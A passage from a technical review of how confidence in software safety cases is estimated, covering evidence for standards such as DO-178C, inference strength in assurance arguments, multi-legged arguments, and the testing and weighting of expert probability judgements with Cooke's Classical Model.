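Graydon and Holloway cite the finding in the US National Academies report *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) that definitive evidence of effectiveness is rarely available for any technique that standards require or recommend. They also cite its criticism that the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of information technology, seems to have had little impact on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities.

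The strongest evidence that safety techniques are effective comes from aviation. DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) observes that no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, although some had been traced to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. This record is close to a direct baseline for the claim that software conforming to the guidance will not cause a serious incident, and an assessor of a conventional new flight-control program could reasonably give it considerable weight.

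The good safety record of software developed to DO-178C is much weaker evidence that the standard is responsible. Careful developers might produce safe software and also conform, without either causing the other. Several participants at Graydon and Holloway's 2014 workshop thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured the correlation between conformance and safety, which would be hard because accidents are rare, standards change and some assessors are more lenient than others. Rushby also doubts that the record will carry over to new assurance methods and new kinds of system, such as those that link aircraft more closely with ground equipment. If the record is due more to experienced teams working on familiar designs than to the standard, conforming to DO-178C won't be enough to give a newcomer the same record.

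Graydon and Holloway worked out how researchers could test a standard. They start with the problem that standards rarely define success. A standard might work by limiting the uncertainty in a claim about the software, by preventing particular known mistakes, by making developers more competent, or by giving certifiers leverage over unsafe designs. The first of these matters most for a confidence figure. In this sense, each requirement acts as a filter for dangerous faults, and a standard's effectiveness depends on how many faults get through all the filters. Graydon and Holloway conclude that too little is known to say whether a standard works in this sense.

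They then compare ways of finding out:

- Researchers could count accidents, or faults found after release, in systems built to different standards. This measures the outcome directly, but the events may be too rare and the companies may refuse to release their records.
- They could run experiments on each required technique and combine the results. Experiments can show causation, but few exist, and a technique may work well only alongside certain others. Even for MC/DC, a demanding form of test coverage widely used in aviation, there is little public data and opinions differ.
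- They could check conditions that a working standard must meet, for instance whether different assessors interpret a requirement in the same way. A failed check would reveal a problem, but passing every check would not show that the standard works.

Some of the obstacles are practical. Companies fear that competitors or plaintiffs will use their fault records against them, and professional engineers have little time to volunteer for experiments. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker to anonymise company data, and a pool of engineers whose employers would lend them as subjects, much as they already let staff review technical papers. The oil companies behind OREDA solved a similar confidentiality problem when they pooled reliability data on pumps and compressors. Software fault data would be harder to pool, but even counts of faults found before and after each kind of check would be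 a great improvement.

### Bounds from partial data

An assessor may not need exact figures to calculate confidence, because a limit in the right direction may be enough. For example, if the assessor knows only that at most 20% of flawed systems pass a check, a pass still raises confidence that a system is not flawed from 0.5 to at least 0.83.

Setting such limits doesn't take an enormous amount of data. Suppose researchers apply a technique to 20 systems known to be flawed, and it catches all 20. With 95% confidence, the pass rate for flawed systems is then below 14%, and a pass raises a confidence of 0.5 to at least 0.88. Supporting the 5% figure in the opening example would take a substantial but feasible experiment, in which the technique caught all of about 60 flawed systems.

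Bounds also help when two checks may miss the same flaws. Suppose each check lets through 20% of flawed systems. If they miss flaws independently, 4% of flawed systems get past both, and two passes raise a confidence of 0.5 to 0.96. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second pass adds nothing, and confidence stays at the 0.83 reached after the first. Basili and Selby's results suggest that the overlap is often partial, since code reading caught more interface faults and functional testing caught more control-flow faults. An assessor who can't tell how far two checks overlap can still use the lower figure.

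A bound holds only for systems like those in the experiment. For other systems, the cautious choice is to use the worst result on record, which supports only a small increase in confidence. The professionals found 28% of the faults in the database program. If a new program has at most one fault, and a reviewer has a 28% chance of finding it, a clean review raises confidence that the program is fault-free from 0.5 to only 0.58. The assessor can justify a higher figure by arguing that the new program is easier to review or that the reviewers are better, but that argument again rests on judgement.

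Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose to test a more ambitious approach. The assessor uses the work done to meet a standard to derive a level of confidence that the software has no faults at all, and from that makes a deliberately cautious prediction of failure-free operation. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program is free of faults, and it then handles 10,000 demands without failing. If the program does have faults, how often they cause failures is unknown. A program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely will probably survive the next 10,000 demands too. The worst case is a failure rate between these extremes, and even then the chance of another 10,000 demands without failure is at least 97%, provided that the future demands resemble the past ones.

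The assessor doesn't have to guess the failure rate of faulty software, one of the hardest inputs to estimate, but still has to supply the initial 90%, and the result depends heavily on it. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed an acceptance test, but only 6 of them (22%) got through a million cases without a failure. Starting from 22% instead of 90%, the same calculation guarantees only a 64% chance of another 10,000 demands without failure.

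## How strongly premises support a safety conclusion

Even if the engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, an overlooked hazard C can still make system S unsafe. The measures against A and B may also work separately but fail when both are needed at once, for instance because they share a backup battery. Any estimate of inference strength, which assumes the premises are true, has to account for both possibilities. More evidence about A and B separately does not strengthen the inference.

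*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) gives an example that separates confidence in a piece of evidence from how strongly that evidence supports a claim. An assessor is 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded a set of tests correctly, but puts the tests' support, on their own, for the claim "the algorithm is correct" at only 17%, because no finite set of tests would cover everything the algorithm can do. The assessor has only 50% confidence in a formal proof that no expert has fully reviewed, but puts its support for the claim at 100%. Reviewing the proof is therefore a better use of time than rerunning the tests.

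### Deductive and inductive steps

If the premises of a deductive step are true, its conclusion must be true, whereas the premises of an inductive step make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. The argument "S has only the hazards A and B, and both are eliminated, so S has no hazards left" is deductive, but it becomes inductive if the word "only" is removed.

Logic alone sets the strength of a deductive step at 1, so no source data are needed to estimate it. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) observe in *Assurance 2.0* that steps in current practice are often inductive. Even a step that looks deductive may not be. Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) point out in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* that engineers usually write claims in ordinary language, and that unless someone can formalise the claims and prove the implication, it is uncertain whether the conclusion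 follows. For example, "eliminated" might mean "cannot occur" in the top step and "occurs less than once in a million hours" in the evidence below it.

### How many figures a case needs

A full Bayesian network table has eight entries for a step with three true-or-false premises and 1,024 for a step with ten. Only one entry in each table is the inference strength, which is the probability of the conclusion when all the premises are true. The others give the probability of the conclusion when at least one premise is false.

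Hobbs and Lloyd (2012), in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*, use a formula to reduce the number of probabilities the analyst must estimate. The analyst decides whether the conclusion needs all the premises or whether each supports it separately, then gives each premise a link strength and adds a leakage factor for whatever the premises leave out. Hobbs and colleagues set the leakage at 0.1 for the claim that a system's hazards are adequately mitigated, so confidence in that claim can't exceed 90%, even if the assessor is certain that the engineers identified and mitigated every hazard.

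In one of Hobbs and Lloyd's examples, the premises are that a safety manual defines three things, and the conclusion is that application developers have the information they need. The probability of the conclusion is 0.4 if only the development constraints are missing, 0.6 if only the product scope is missing and 0.2 if only the system's safe state is missing. If more than one is missing, the corresponding probabilities are multiplied. Graydon and Holloway found no stated way to obtain link strengths or leakage factors. They also did not understand the claims well enough to vary the example, because they could not see how developers could have a 20% chance of adequate information without knowing the system's safe state.

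Zhao and colleagues use a fixed pattern that needs nine probabilities for each step, besides confidence in the premises. In the example about system S, two of the nine concern whether the hazard list is complete and whether the engineers could obtain information about hazards not on it. One concerns the rule that a system without hazards is safe. The other six cover exceptions arising from people, machines, methods, materials, the environment and measurement, and Zhao and colleagues set all six to zero.

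A four-entry table then combines the two probabilities about the hazard list. If the list is incomplete, the premises have a 0.8 probability of being adequate when more information was obtainable, and a probability of 1 when it was not. A probability of 1 makes some sense if confidence means justified belief, since nobody can blame engineers for missing what they could not have known, but none if confidence means the probability that S is safe, because an undiscoverable hazard can still kill people.

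For an argument with 100 steps and three premises per step, the totals are:

| Approach | Figures per step | Figures for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full probability table | 8 | 800 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 9, plus a table with 4 entries | 1,300 |
| Hobbs and Lloyd | 3 link strengths and 1 leakage factor | 400, plus 100 choices of how to combine premises |
| Inference strength only | 1 | 100 |

These totals leave out confidence in the evidence at the bottom of the argument. They are realistic for an actual case. Hobbs and colleagues chose their railway example because it was compact enough for a paper, yet it has 58 claims, 5 strategy nodes and 42 pieces of evidence. If it is a simple tree, it has 104 links. With one number for each link, a leakage factor for each claim and strategy, and a confidence figure for each piece of evidence, it needs 209 numbers.

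The last row of the table corresponds to a cautious shortcut. Nešić and colleagues consider probabilities for cases with false premises "typically impossible to estimate reliably", so they calculate only a lower limit on belief in the conclusion. Multiplying the probability that all the premises are true by the inference strength gives such a limit. They also argue that if a conclusion can be true when a premise is false, the argument contains an unnecessary premise. That claim is too strict for inductive steps, since a program may be correct even if its testers were careless. But leaving out such cases can only make the result too low, which is usually the safer mistake. The shortcut removes most of the figures, but it still needs an inference strength for each step, and that figure still has no source.

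### Choosing weights

Methods that average confidence over several hazards also need a weight for each. Graydon and Holloway found only equal weights, and no justification for them. Equal weights are right only if failing to control each hazard would be equally bad for safety.

A hazard's share of the total risk is a more defensible weight. Suppose that hazards A and B, left uncontrolled, would each cause an accident about once in 100 years, and that A's accident would kill five people and B's would kill one. Then A should get five-sixths of the weight. If the assessor has 95% confidence that A is controlled and 60% that B is, equal weights give an average of 77.5%, while risk-based weights give 89%. If the death tolls were swapped, the risk-based average would be 66%.

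Accident rates are hard to find because, for example, nobody will run a railway without its signalling to see how often trains collide. Component data help only with hazards caused by parts wearing out. Zeng, Lu and Zhong used unequal weights in an example about engine software, giving 0.312 to the anti-ice requirement and 0.188 to signal monitoring. Such weights rest on opinions, which are no better founded when the weights are given to three decimal places.

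Interactions between hazards add more weights. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an argument over two hazards needs three parts, one for each hazard alone and one for both together. They also consider a part for a hazard that recurs while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Ten hazards form 45 pairs, plus larger combinations. In practice, an assessor would group most of these under "everything else", as Bloomfield and Rushby do, and would then have to guess the weight of that category without a list of what it contains.

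### Why there is no baseline for argument steps

A baseline for inference strength would require a set of past argument steps of the same kind, all with true premises, and a count of how many had true conclusions. Several obstacles make such a baseline difficult to establish.

Engineers write each step of the argument for one system. The step "all identified hazards are controlled, so the system is safe" could appear in the cases for a water pump and a driverless train, but the chance of having missed a hazard is very different. An analyst could group steps by industry, novelty and method of hazard analysis, but the groups would soon become too small to give a useful failure rate.

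Outsiders can rarely collect the steps in safety arguments, because the arguments are generally confidential. Even a company searching its own archive would seldom find a record of whether each step held. If a system runs for twenty years without an accident, its hazard list may have been complete, or the missing hazard may never have arisen. After an accident, investigators look for causes and have no particular reason to trace them to a numbered step in the safety case. They would also have to check that the premises were true, because an accident caused by a hazard listed as controlled shows that a premise was false but doesn't show whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

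The amount of data needed is also large. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of step holds at least 99% of the time, researchers would need about 299 independent examples with no failures. Even 99% may not be enough for a long argument. If 100 steps each held 99% of the time and failed independently, the chance that all of them held would be about 37%.

Steps that apply a standard technique have more data behind them, because experiments on testing or code review bear on them directly. Steps near the top of the argument, where engineers combine everything into a claim about the whole system, have the least.

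### Making every step deductive

Bloomfield and Rushby would remove most of these figures by making the steps deductive. For a step over hazards, they ask in their manifesto for evidence that the list is complete and that the claim distributes over its elements. In the example, the first condition covers the overlooked hazard C. The second means that S is safe as a whole if it is safe from each hazard separately, which covers the shared battery. Once the engineers have added both conditions as side-claims, the conclusion follows, and the inference strength is 1.

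The deductive version moves the unsupported number from the inference to a side-claim. The earlier figures were 90% for the elimination of hazards A and B and 85% for the completeness of the hazard list. If an incomplete list would mean that S is unsafe, the inference strength in the inductive version is 0.85, and multiplying gives 76.5%. In the deductive version, the inference strength is 1, but confidence in the side-claim "the hazard list is complete" is 0.85, so the result is again 76.5%.

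Moving the doubt from the inference to a side-claim is still worthwhile, because engineers can investigate a side-claim more easily. "The inference has strength 0.85" is hard to investigate, but they can look for evidence that a hazard list is complete by commissioning a second analysis or searching accident records. Some side-claims can also be settled outright. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, test coverage has to be measured on the program as it will run, not on its source code. An assessor can check which one the testers used, so confidence in this side-claim is either 1 or 0. Likewise, if an argument covers the twelve valves on a drawing, anybody can count them. Nobody has to estimate a confidence figure for closed lists like this, but hazard lists still need one because there is no master list to compare them with.

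Evidence that a hazard list is complete also needs its own argument. The argument "Two competent teams found no further hazards, so the list is complete" is inductive. Adding the side-claim "competent teams would have found any further hazard" makes it deductive, but then someone has to estimate how likely the side-claim is to be true. At some point an assessor has to supply a figure without further argument.

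Bloomfield and Rushby don't claim that every step can be made deductive. Their 2025 report keeps an optional factor for inference strength, set to 1 unless the developer or assessor changes it. In their manifesto, they suggest marking an unfinished step with an unsupported side-claim as a reminder that something is missing. One of their examples there lists two doubts about a Bayesian network, namely whether the probabilities obtained from experts are valid and whether they are repeatable. Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure that these are the only doubts, so they class the step as inductive. They add that the full conditional distributions such a network needs can seldom be derived credibly, which largely concedes Graydon and Holloway's point for that kind of model.

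A more promising part of the proposal is that engineers should develop theories, such as a theory of sound testing, separately from any one safety case and reuse them. If many cases relied on the same theory and side-claims, somebody could record how often each side-claim later proved false. Those records could become a baseline for some inferences, though probably not for judging whether a novel system's hazard list is complete.

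Multiplying confidence in the premises by confidence in the side-claim assumes that the two are independent. They might not be, since a hurried team could both mishandle hazard A and overlook hazard C. The assumption makes little difference here, because with confidence of 90% and 85%, the chance that both are true must lie between 75% and 85%, however they are related. Dependence can matter far more when two lines of support back the same claim.

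### Two lines of support

Engineers often support an important claim in two different ways, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. For example, a former British defence standard, 00-55, suggested combining a logical proof that software is correct with statistical testing.

The confidence gained from a second line of evidence depends on how far it overlaps with the first. Bloomfield and Rushby take two lines that each give 49% confidence. Together they give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby put independence into a side-claim, which can lower the combined confidence below that of one line alone. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, an automated examination of the code, gives 90%. Combined, they give 99.5%, but 90% confidence in the side-claim that the two are adequately diverse and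 independent lowers this to 89.5%. If the side-claim concerns only independence, this reduction is too large, because the tests still give 95% when the two lines overlap completely. Applying the 90% only to the gain from the second line gives about 99%.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined how proof and testing together support a claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The proof can mislead if the specification is wrong, and the tests can mislead if the oracle, the means of judging whether each test passed, is wrong. Engineers may well derive the oracle from the specification, so the two could be wrong together. Even in the simplest case, where the proof succeeds and no test fails, an expert must supply 12 parameters for the model.

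In one calculation, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the proof process is otherwise infallible, and the system has passed 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt about the claim is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong. With the other inputs unchanged, the doubt rises to 0.098, more than 400 times as high, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. An assessor would therefore need to know how often a wrong specification leads to a wrong oracle, and it is hard to imagine a dataset that would show this for a new system.

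In Littlewood and Wright's most encouraging example, the doubt is 0.12 with either the proof or the tests alone and 0.045 with both. However, the example strangely assumes that the oracle has a 62% chance of being wrong if the specification is right, but only a 29% chance if the specification is wrong. The paper describes the association as positive, but the printed probabilities make it negative. With a positive association of the same size, the paper's formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 for both, against 0.12 for the proof alone and 0.13 for the tests alone, so combining them still helps, but much less. In another example, where the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be right and 70% likely to be right together, adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 0.074 to 0.062.

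A second line of argument can lower confidence even when it succeeds. Littlewood and Wright cautiously assume that a system will always pass verification against a wrong specification but may fail against a correct one. A pass is therefore slight evidence that the specification is wrong. If a wrong specification almost always means a wrong test oracle, the pass also casts doubt on the test results, and this doubt can outweigh the confidence that verification adds.

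Favourable evidence can also reduce confidence when a case rests on a single line of argument. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence in the claim from 0.996 to 0.668. The expert initially believes that the system fails about 4 times in 10,000 demands, which satisfies the claim but should have produced about seven failures during the tests. The absence of failures suggests that the test oracle can't recognise them, and the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from under 1% to 47%. In this model, a wrong oracle often comes with a wrong specification, and a system built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable.

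Littlewood and Wright found such cases partly by searching for them numerically, and they take no position on whether experts judging real systems would hold such beliefs. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a second line of support often lowers confidence. They do show that, without figures for the dependence, an assessor can't assume that favourable evidence raises confidence or say by how much.

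Finding where dependence might arise is easier than measuring it. Hobbs and colleagues began their work after a piece of test equipment was found to have been out of calibration. The safety case had already been issued, and the discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. They propose recording who produced and approved each piece of evidence and with what equipment. In their railway example, one engineer had approved almost all the verification reports, and doubting her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%. They treat their confidence figures as starting points for such comparisons and do not claim that the figures are accurate. An assessor can use the result to decide whose work to check first, but it does not show how likely that engineer is to have approved a bad report.

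## How expert probabilities are tested

The proposals that Graydon and Holloway reviewed offered no substantial evidence that experts' figures can be trusted, but other fields have produced some. Since the late 1980s, researchers in areas such as nuclear safety, volcanology and public health have asked experts for probabilities about quantities whose true values the researchers knew or would soon learn, and scored the answers against those values.

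### What a good estimate looks like

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, compare estimating a risk to guessing the number of marbles in a jar. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, so if the jar holds 250 marbles, a guess of 240 is more accurate than 230. Informativeness depends on how narrow the expert's range is, so "between 240 and 260" is more informative than "between 100 and 500".

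Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things prove true, and judging it requires many estimates. If an expert gives a 90% range for the number of items in each of 100 jars, about 90 of the ranges should contain the true number. An expert is overconfident if only 60 do, and underconfident if all 100 do. Likewise, about nine in ten of the true-or-false claims that an assessor rates at 90% should prove true.

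A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. A narrow range also doesn't show that an expert knows more. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues analysed forecasts of political, economic and military events from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. Participants who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated than the rest.

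"Expert" can mean someone whose qualifications and experience earn their opinion extra weight, or someone whose estimates have turned out to be unusually good. Organisations usually choose experts by reputation and hope that they also have a record of good estimates. Rae and Alexander describe an experiment in which insurance underwriters were asked about death rates in the population, a subject they dealt with at work. The underwriters did only slightly better than lay people.

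### A test on ten questions

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities, and only 5 of the true values fall inside. A calibrated expert has a 0.9 chance of capturing each value. If the questions are independent, the chance of capturing 5 or fewer is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), for k from 0 to 5,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of ten. The sum is 0.0016, or 0.16%. It is far more likely that the expert is overconfident than that a calibrated expert was so unlucky.

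| True values inside the 90% ranges | Chance that a calibrated expert does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 26% |
| 7 of 10 | 7.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 1.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.16% |

Ten questions are enough to expose gross overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. By the usual convention, an expert who gives 90% ranges fails if a well-calibrated expert would have less than a 5% chance of scoring that low, so capturing 7 of the 10 true values is a pass. An expert whose "90%" ranges capture only 70% of true values would pass about 65% of the time.

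### The Classical Model

The best documented method for testing and combining expert probabilities is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. The analyst asks each expert the questions of interest, which existing data cannot answer, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control, one calibration question concerned 11,277 samples of raw ground beef that inspectors had tested for salmonella in 2016. The 48 experts had to estimate how many tested positive, and the correct answer was 200.

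Experts usually give three figures for each question: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and a calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in them. The analyst compares these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, by calculating

I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

over the four intervals. I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert who answers n questions, 2nI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a value of 2nI at least as large as the one observed. Despite its name, it measures calibration and not closeness to the true value.

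Here are the scores for three imaginary experts who each answer ten questions:

| Expert | Below the 5th percentile | 5th percentile to median | Median to 95th percentile | Above the 95th percentile | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

Ben is overconfident, since half of the ten true values fall outside his ranges. Clara's ranges contain all ten, so she would do perfectly on the simpler test. But her medians are all too low, which would almost never happen to a calibrated expert.

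The information score is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true value and every expert's percentiles, and extends it by 10%. The score is Σ p × ln(p / r), where r is the share of this interval between neighbouring percentiles. Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 1,000. If Anna's three percentiles are 100, 300 and 500, she scores 0.58. If Ben's are 200, 300 and 400, his range is half as wide as Anna's and he scores 1.16, twice as much.

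An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the scores on this question are typical, Anna's product is about 0.39 and Ben's is about 0.016, so Anna would get 96% of the weight on a panel of two. Statistical accuracy dominates because it commonly varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information varies much less. The analyst usually also sets a cutoff below which an expert gets no weight, choosing it to make the combined judgement score as well as possible. With the cutoff, experts get their best long-run score by stating what they really believe.

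The combined judgement is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles is easier but can give badly wrong results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but which both would reject. Averaging the distributions assigns probability to both experts' ranges.

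The method can test computer models as well as human experts. Researchers have used it to weight models that forecast the course of COVID-19, and they could score a language model in the same way.

### How well the experts did

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analyses 33 studies commissioned between 2006 and March 2015 by professional clients such as the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. The panels had 4 to 21 members, who answered 7 to 17 calibration questions.

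Of the 320 experts, 93 (29%) passed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, and half scored below 0.005. With ten questions and three percentiles, a perfectly calibrated expert fails only about 3% of the time, so bad luck cannot explain these results. Most of the experts were overconfident, even though they were specialists answering questions from their own fields.

The same data also contain some of the best evidence in favour of experts. In 26 of the 33 panels, the best expert passed. The ratio of the best member's statistical accuracy score to the worst member's averaged 890,000 (geometric mean). A client who could identify the best expert would therefore do far better than one who chose a panel member at random.

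A client who can't identify the best expert can still average all the experts' distributions with equal weights. Colson and Cooke's published scores show that the equal-weight combination passed in 32 of the 33 studies, even though most of the individual experts failed. When overconfident experts disagree, their narrow ranges lie in different places, so the average covers more of the possibilities, but the combined range is often very wide.

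### Whether weighting by performance helps

Colson and Cooke scored performance weighting and equal weighting on the same questions used to set the performance weights, and performance weighting did better in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence for performance weighting, because the weights were chosen to do well on those questions. It would be fairer to score both methods on the questions of interest, but researchers rarely learn the answers.

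The usual substitute is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights using some of the calibration questions and scores the result on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions to set the weights. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose eight, and they averaged the scores over all of them. They compared the two kinds of weighting by their combined score, which is statistical accuracy times information. Performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, and the probability of so many wins by chance is about 0.001. The ratio of the performance-weighted score to the other score ranged from 0.44 to about 7.5 across the studies.

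Earlier tests had given mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the issue, removed one calibration question at a time and found performance weighting ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weighting. They give the example of a coin, where one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weights, and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert's weight becomes four times the second's. The combined probability of heads rises to 0.68, which leaves only 0.32 for the removed tail, the result being predicted. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. The objection is sound and is a good reason to hold back several questions at once.

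The 26 wins come from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, performance-weighted combinations had about twice the information score of equal-weight ones but only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy. The combined score multiplies the two measures, so performance weighting still scores about 1.5 times as high (2 × 0.75). Someone deciding whether a system is safe might not accept that trade-off, because a range that wrongly excludes a high accident rate can do much more harm than one that is too wide.

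Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, including the original 33, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. Its statistical accuracy on held-back questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues call the loss modest, which may be right, but the held-back set often contains only two or three questions, too few to reveal much overconfidence.

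The weights can also be unstable. In one study about ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 calibration questions, and the analysts calculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and seven of them received all the weight from some sets and none from others. Cross-validation therefore supports the general method more than any particular weights.

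For single best guesses, most of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that the equal-weight average of experts' medians typically had 1.46 times the error of the median of an equal-weight combination of their full distributions, and 1.65 times the error of the median of a performance-weighted combination. Combining full distributions with equal weights thus reduced the error by about 32%, and performance weighting raised the reduction to 39%. A client has to decide whether the extra gain is worth the work of finding good calibration questions.

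In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) applied five statistical tests to the same 530 experts to check whether these findings depend on the choice of test. Of these experts, 27% passed the standard test. Between 17% and 62% passed the others, depending on the test and on how the analysts filled in the probabilities between the percentiles. The most lenient test is relatively insensitive to true values far out in the tails, where overconfidence shows up, so its 62% pass rate offers little reassurance for safety work. Performance weighting gave better statistical accuracy than equal weighting on four of the five tests, but this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights.

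Cooke is an author of all three analyses, and users of his method have produced nearly all the data from professional studies. But the data are public, so critics can check the calculations. Critics mainly dispute what the scores mean.

### Whether skill on calibration questions carries over

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, questioned whether scores on calibration questions should decide how much weight an expert's judgement gets. According to Rae and Alexander's account, they argue that these scores mainly reflect skill at expressing uncertainty. A person who knows little about the subject but gives sensibly wide ranges could outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to expect the higher scorer to do better on the questions of interest.

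Cooke agrees that the weights reward calibration and says that is their purpose. He sees no reason why someone who is well calibrated on one set of questions would not be well calibrated on another set from the same field. In his response, also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he complains that the critics made no use of the public data on expert performance. In the subtitle of their rejoinder, *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015), Bolger and Rowe state that only experimental evidence will determine whether weighting is useful.

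Part of the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Cross-validation shows that experts' performance on some calibration questions predicts their performance on others, but not that it predicts their performance on the questions of interest, which they may find harder or different in kind. Calibration questions need known answers, so they tend to concern measurable things, while the client needs a judgement about something nobody has measured yet.

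Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts are just noise. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by shuffling the answers to each question among the experts. If no expert were consistently better than the others, the real panel's average statistical accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of its scrambled panels in about 2 or 3 of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore consistently better than their colleagues, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have no real differences.

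Forecasting tournaments come closer to a direct test, because organisers eventually learn the answers to the questions that matter. In the tournament that Hanea and colleagues studied, most questions resolved within a year. They grouped the previous year's best performers together without telling them, and this group beat the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. Weighting individual members by performance brought only a slight further gain. The Good Judgment Project, a much larger team in the same tournament, selected about 2% of its more than 3,000 forecasters as "superforecasters" and won. This is the strongest evidence that a good record predicts later success.

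Even so, the tournament questions resembled one another from year to year, and the evidence that performance carries over is much weaker when the tasks differ. In one of the first tests of the Classical Model, published in 1988, experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well on general-knowledge questions, but the experienced ones did much better on questions from their own field. Performance on the general questions did not predict performance in the field. This result favours experience, and it also shows that calibration can depend on the subject. Bolger and Rowe's doubt is therefore reasonable when the calibration questions are only loosely related to the question of interest, but Cooke has the better case when they are closely related.

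### Asking and combining

Good questioning can reduce some errors before anyone calculates a weight. People who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it, a bias called anchoring, so it helps to ask for upper and lower bounds first. Experts also give too much weight to whatever the question describes in most detail. If a briefing covers operator error at length and mechanical failure in a sentence, their estimates will lean towards operator error. Practice questions with feedback reduce overconfidence, at least on similar questions. Rae and Alexander found mixed evidence on breaking a problem into parts. Errors in the separate estimates may cancel out, but the breakdown itself may be wrong.

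Averaging works because errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. If two people guess 240 and 270 for a jar of 250 marbles, their errors average 15, but their average guess of 255 is off by only 5. If they guess 260 and 280, both are too high, and their average guess is off by 20, the same as the average of their errors. Averaging is therefore never worse than picking one of the guesses at random, but it can't remove an error that everybody shares.

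Discussion is less certain to help. It helps if people recognise the right answer when they hear it, but this is rarely the case with risk estimates, and a group may follow its most confident member. To keep the benefits of discussion and limit the harm, Hanea and colleagues had participants make private estimates, see and discuss one another's answers, and then make second private estimates, which the organisers averaged. Most of those who changed their minds moved towards the actual outcome, and the more active participants in the discussion had better scores. But no comparison group made a second estimate without discussion, and keen participants may have been better forecasters anyway. Hanea and colleagues also report that in the Delphi method, which Zeng, Lu and Zhong recommend, answers may converge over the rounds without becoming more accurate, and that feedback seems to work better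 if it includes the experts' reasons.

Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more elaborate processing improves forecasts of risk. In research on maritime accidents alone, one review found more than thirty papers that combined expert opinions in Bayesian networks. Most of these papers suggested that the networks were more objective or less biased, but none showed that they were more accurate. The Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for deriving weights, has no better support. One paper reported that using this method made managers feel more confident, which is a drawback if the estimates are no better.

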